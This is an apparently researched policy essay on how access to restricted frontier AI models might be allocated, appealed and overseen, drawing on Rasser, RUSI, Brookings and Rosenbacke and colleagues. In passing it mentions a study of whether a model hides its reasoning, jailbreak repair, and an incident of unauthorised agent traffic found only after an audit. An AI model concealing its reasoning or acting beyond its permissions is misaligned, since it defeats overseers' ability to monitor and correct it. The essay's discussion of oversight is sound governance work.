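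The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap then narrows because the leader has little loss left to remove while the meek developer keeps improving. With these values, the difference in loss peaks after a little over three years, at about 24 per cent of the above-floor loss that both started with. It shrinks to about 10 per cent after ten years and less than 2 per cent after twenty. With an older estimate of how fast returns diminish, the peak comes at about ten years.

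People who only want to run a model could catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls 9-fold a year, which they consider a cautious estimate. They also found that cheap models had rapidly closed most of their gap with the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap might have been steady or growing.

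The paper expresses doubt that its model holds for newer training methods. Its formula describes how well a language model imitates a fixed body of human text, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a language model skills that aren't in the text. A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, only a tiny part of ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a language model that can't add could predict text almost as well as one that can.

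Restricted release creates a further problem for Gundlach and colleagues' argument. They predict that meek developers and users will catch up, assuming that the developers get the same improvements in algorithms as the leader and that the users can buy the best models. Neither assumption holds if leading developers keep both their methods and their best models to themselves. The predicted convergence therefore can't show that restriction is harmless, since restriction might prevent it.

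Their forecast is also the opposite of the one in Nardo's post, where insiders' advantage grows every quarter. The two forecasts use different measures, and the AI Futures figures depend on AI enormously speeding up its own improvement. If that happens, a developer could open a large research lead within months, long before diminishing returns helped anyone else. Otherwise, a four-month lag may remain tolerable or shrink further.

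Gundlach and colleagues call the period when a few organisations have much better models than everyone else a "governance window". Trusted organisations could use it to learn how powerful models behave and to design safeguards before everyone has them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small groups could also use the time to accumulate power. A developer that helped to write the rules during the window might keep the benefit even after losing its technical lead.

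They also expect convergence to be least reliable in direct contests, where a small advantage can decide who wins and the side with more computing power may keep pulling ahead. Much of politics involves such contests. A tax office only needs a good model to summarise letters, but a campaign group in a lawsuit against a developer would want a model at least as good as the developer's.

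## How could access be restricted without narrowing who has influence?

If the best model is restricted, a campaign group with a lawsuit this year can't wait for weaker models to catch up. It has to ask for access, and a developer or an official can usually refuse without giving a reason. Several proposals would change who decides, what they have to publish and whether an applicant can appeal.

### Three applicants for one model

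Take a hypothetical developer that restricts a model because it is unusually good at finding software flaws. Three invented organisations apply for it:

- A hospital network with two million patients wants to scan its own systems.
- The cyber-defence agency of a medium-sized American ally wants to scan its country's power grid.
- A safety research group with six staff wants to test whether the model hides its reasoning, and needs a version with reduced safeguards.

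The table gives a guess at how each would fare.

| Applicant | Company's own list | Government's unpublished list | Public criteria with an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | Probably refused as too small | Possibly accepted, but can't find out how to qualify | Accepted for its own systems if it passes a security check |
| Foreign agency | Possibly accepted, until the developer's government objects | Depends on relations between the two governments | Accepted for a fixed period, with written reasons if anyone ends it early |
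| Research group | Probably refused, or offered the ordinary version | Probably refused | Refused at first over security, then accepted on stricter terms |

If the company applied Project Glasswing's standards, the hospital network would probably be too small to qualify. The research group wants the riskiest version and would bring in almost no revenue.

Officials might care more about hospitals, but the network would struggle to learn the officials' rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four government bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act to get the American rules. The non-profit later narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the text of the voluntary framework for reviewing models and documents identifying the "trusted partners". *White House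 Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect and privileged internal documents. A judge could still order the framework's release.

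Public criteria wouldn't necessarily give more groups access. A six-person group in a shared office probably can't protect a model with reduced safeguards, and a fair panel might well turn it down. But the group would know that security was the problem, and could offer to do the work on the developer's premises instead. If it were just left off a list, it might never learn why.

### Who should write the criteria?

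Even a modest criterion can involve political choices. Suppose a developer decides to give a model first to "credible defenders". An American company may think of the firms whose software Americans use, while people in a smaller country may think of their own cyber-defence agency. If the company wanted to favour democracies, its staff would have to decide which governments count, including allies that are becoming less democratic. An elected legislature has a better claim to make these choices than whichever developer currently has the best model.

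Sorting models into tiers doesn't determine who should get access to the most capable ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as capability rises. Anyone could use the bottom tier anonymously, users of the middle tier would register, and the top tier would be for vetted organisations and purposes. All three applicants want a top-tier model, so they would still need to know how the vetting works.

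Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI sees good reasons for tiers of access but asks who sets them, on what published criteria and with what recourse for those left out. She thinks "trusted partner" is a political label standing in for a technical one. She proposes that developers, evaluators and governments build a shared standard in stages. They would first agree on a vocabulary for access and publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do to qualify. Formal standards would come later.

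RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* distinguishes between black-box access, where a tester can only send questions and read the answers, and white-box access, where the tester can also inspect the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between. It also borrows computer security's principle of least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. Under this principle, the hospital network could scan its own code without getting a version of the model that attacks other people's systems. The research group could get deeper access, but only for one study.

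A shared standard would cost fairly little, since it mostly takes staff time. Hurel adds that it could help developers resist political pressure, because a company that negotiates its terms alone is easier to pressure. But a standard cannot overrule a refusal, and the organisations that write it may be those that already have access. Participants at a RUSI event wanted more involvement from outside Western institutions, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. That involvement would matter a lot to many foreign agencies.

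### An agency with legal powers

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review the security of each frontier model for 30 days before release. The agency would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body.

If someone later reported an urgent danger, the agency would check that specific claim within 72 hours. It could then issue a temporary order, which courts could review and which would lapse if the agency didn't publish written findings within 30 days. The agency could also match its response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might need only a repair and some monitoring, while a more serious flaw might justify limiting access to fewer users.

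This would have given officials better options in June than withdrawing two models worldwide. But Rasser's agency would judge models, and developers would presumably still choose their customers. To help the three applicants, Congress would also have to let the agency set criteria for access and hear appeals from those refused.

Appeals by customers matter because a developer may settle for terms that don't suit its customers. Rasser describes a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had no legal authority for its directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so Legion probably regained access because of Anthropic's negotiations rather than its own lawsuit.

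Rasser cites estimates of $84 million and $100 million a year for a well-equipped Center, which now has about 30 staff. These figures don't include a system for handling applications. If 10,000 organisations applied and each application took two working days, the agency would need about 90 more people. Anthropic expects far higher demand, so the agency would have to approve whole categories of applicants, such as every hospital with a certified security team.

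### Banning unjust discrimination

A developer may also refuse applicants because they compete with it. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival might buy.

In the Brookings commentary *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose barring companies that sell access to models from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, and from cutting off customers that compete with them elsewhere. Railways and telephone companies have had similar duties. Google gives Brookings unrestricted donations, but the proposal would constrain Google and so appears to go against its interests.

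If the hospital network also sold scheduling software that competed with one of the developer's products, the ban would stop the developer from refusing the network access for that reason. The ban wouldn't help the research group, because a developer can justly refuse anyone with weak security if it also refuses friends with weak security.

A developer that wants to hurt a competitor can call its decision a safety judgement, and a regulator or court would need evidence to reject that claim. Published criteria would supply some of that evidence, because the hospital network could show that it met them and that a partner with worse security was given access. A ban is therefore much more useful with published criteria than without them. A ban would cost the government fairly little to write but a lot to enforce, because developers can afford long legal cases. The European Union already has comparable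 rules for large online platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend them to generative AI services.

### Guaranteed access for researchers and safety institutes

A legal right of access would help the research group more. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. Researchers who want data from a very large platform, such as Facebook, apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator approves them, the platform must provide the data even if the study might embarrass it. The platform can propose an alternative only on limited grounds, such as security.

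Something similar for AI would have to cover data and computing as well as permission, as the title of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) implies. A right to test a model is of little use to six people who can't pay for thousands of hours of computing. The paper cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation that was introduced in the House of Representatives in July and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

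Government safety institutes have more money but can also lose access. The American administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, but withdrew the request in October (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The British minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the withdrawal. When a reporter asked whether it would last, he said that countries relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

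Parliament could make access more secure by requiring developers to give the institute any powerful model before selling it in Britain. Developers could appeal to a British court if the institute asked for too much. But the law would have the same gap as the EU's AI Act, since a developer could avoid it by not selling the model in Britain. The American government could also order a developer not to comply.

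Mandatory access for an institute also increases a government's influence without necessarily increasing anyone else's. A minister could tell the institute to avoid awkward subjects. One remedy would be to let independent researchers use the institute's secure computers. The six-person group could then run its study without storing anything itself, and publish results that neither the minister nor the developer had chosen.

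### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues address a different problem, that nobody may be able to stop a dangerous decision. But their three measures could also improve decisions about access.

The first measure would make a named person responsible for every important decision. Before acting, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who made the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it, and would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The challengers' names would stay private so that junior staff could object safely.

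For access, this would mean that the developer gave the research group a refusal with a date and an executive's name on it. The developer would also publish how many applicants it refused and how many refusals it changed after a challenge. If it changed none for years, the appeals would look like a formality.

The second measure is a supervisor inside each developer who can stop any action on a published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would contribute to a pool that pays the supervisors, and a developer's chief executive could not dismiss its supervisor. Embedded evaluators have some of the necessary access but none of this authority. The White House Accord doesn't provide it either. CNA reported that each signatory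 aims to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January 2027, but did not report that any outsider could halt a release.

The third measure is to publish two durations for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team takes to complete a review whose scope it fixed in advance. If a developer builds a model every four months and each review takes five, it will release new models before reviewers have finished checking the previous ones.

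Rosenbacke and colleagues say that no particular ratio is safe, since a long review can still be poor. They therefore want each developer to state in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step. The Hugging Face incident shows why delays in checking matter. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May, but only understood its wider significance after an audit in July.

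A developer could start much of this next week, but other parts need an agreement with outsiders or a law. The table's last row extends the scheme to access, which Rosenbacke and colleagues don't cover.

| Measure | One company alone | With a contract | With a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-makers | Keep records and publish summaries | A supervisor reads the full records | Penalties for missing or false records |
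| Supervisor | Publish who can stop what, and who can override them | An outsider can stop listed actions | The power also covers developers that refuse to sign |
| Building and checking times | Publish both times and the required checks | The supervisor measures them, and missed checks cause a pause | Every developer has the same duty |
| Access | Publish criteria and give reasons for refusals | An outside panel hears appeals | The criteria and appeals also bind officials |

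The measures in the first column would burden a company little, because they reveal how it makes decisions rather than how its models work. A developer that accepted a binding pause alone, however, could fall behind its competitors, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that such contracts should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. Even then, a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, so they think lasting oversight needs a law. Nobody has tried the whole scheme. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if developers adopt the scheme.

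### Would applicants game published criteria?

Some applicants would game published criteria for access. A criminal could set up a company that met every requirement, and a real company could exaggerate how many people depended on it. Criteria are harder to game if they rely on things an outsider can check, such as a hospital's licence or the result of a security inspection. Officials can also publish the requirements for applicants while keeping secret the tests that measure how dangerous a model is, because a hospital needs to know what security it must have, not which attacks the model can carry out.

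Developers could also game a requirement to report how many applications they refuse, by discouraging weak applicants before they apply. An outside body would therefore have to check a sample of enquiries as well as formal refusals.

### Are appeals too slow?

An ordinary court case would be too slow for appeals over access. If a developer restricts a model for three months, winning an appeal after six is useless. The rules should therefore set short deadlines, perhaps two weeks for a first decision and a month for an appeal.

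Rasser would let a government order lapse when officials miss their deadline. That makes sense for an order against a company, but handing over a dangerous model because a panel was late would be reckless. Limited access would be a safer default. Until the panel decided, the hospital network could ask an approved security firm to scan its systems, and the research group could start its study on an ordinary version of the model.

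### Would the independent body be captured?

An agency that oversees AI developers could come under their influence, particularly if its experts used to work for them or hoped to. Rasser's safeguards include fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a waiting period before they can take industry jobs, several competing evaluators, and an expiry date unless Congress renews the agency. He wants taxpayers to fund it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a smaller private body that would judge developers' answers about who can stop what. Developers and large investors would fund this body, but no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of the money, and no organisation under review would have a seat.

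Public money makes an agency less dependent on industry but more dependent on politicians, while a levy on industry does roughly the reverse. Fixed terms may protect American officials less than Rasser hopes. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals.

Rasser replies that the current system is worse, because outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* similarly argues that elite capture speeds up when connected companies get early access, and that improvised systems make this more likely. Both are probably right about 2026. But Rasser goes too far when he says that an agency would have strictly less risk of capture. A captured agency could last for decades and make its favouritism look official. Published reasons and outside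 appeals offer some protection, because they make it easier to notice when the agency keeps ruling in favour of the same few companies.

### Does each new user add risk?

The strongest objection is that a partner's employee may misuse the model, or a thief may steal the partner's login. Testers also pose a risk. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, access for outside evaluators varies widely between companies and countries, and there is no common framework for granting it.

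Suppose each partner independently has a probability $p$ of a serious breach in a year. With $n$ partners, the chance of at least one breach is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each partner's yearly chance of a breach, $p$, is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one breach a year among 200 partners is 18.1 per cent. Adding the three applicants raises it to 18.4 per cent if they are as secure as the others, and to 20.6 per cent if each is ten times as likely to have a breach. With 1,000 partners as secure as the original 200, it is 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and breaches aren't all equally harmful, but the example makes it seem reasonable to limit the number of partners and to insist on good security.

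They don't show that the largest companies should get the places. A big company with thousands of users may be more likely to have a breach than a small group working in a locked room. Least privilege also reduces the harm from a breach, because someone who steals the hospital network's login could scan only that network's systems.

Refusing an applicant has risks too. If the hospital network doesn't get the model, it may not find a flaw before an attacker does. A panel that considers only the risks of granting access will refuse too many applicants, so it should also have to estimate in its written reasons what could happen to the applicant without the model.
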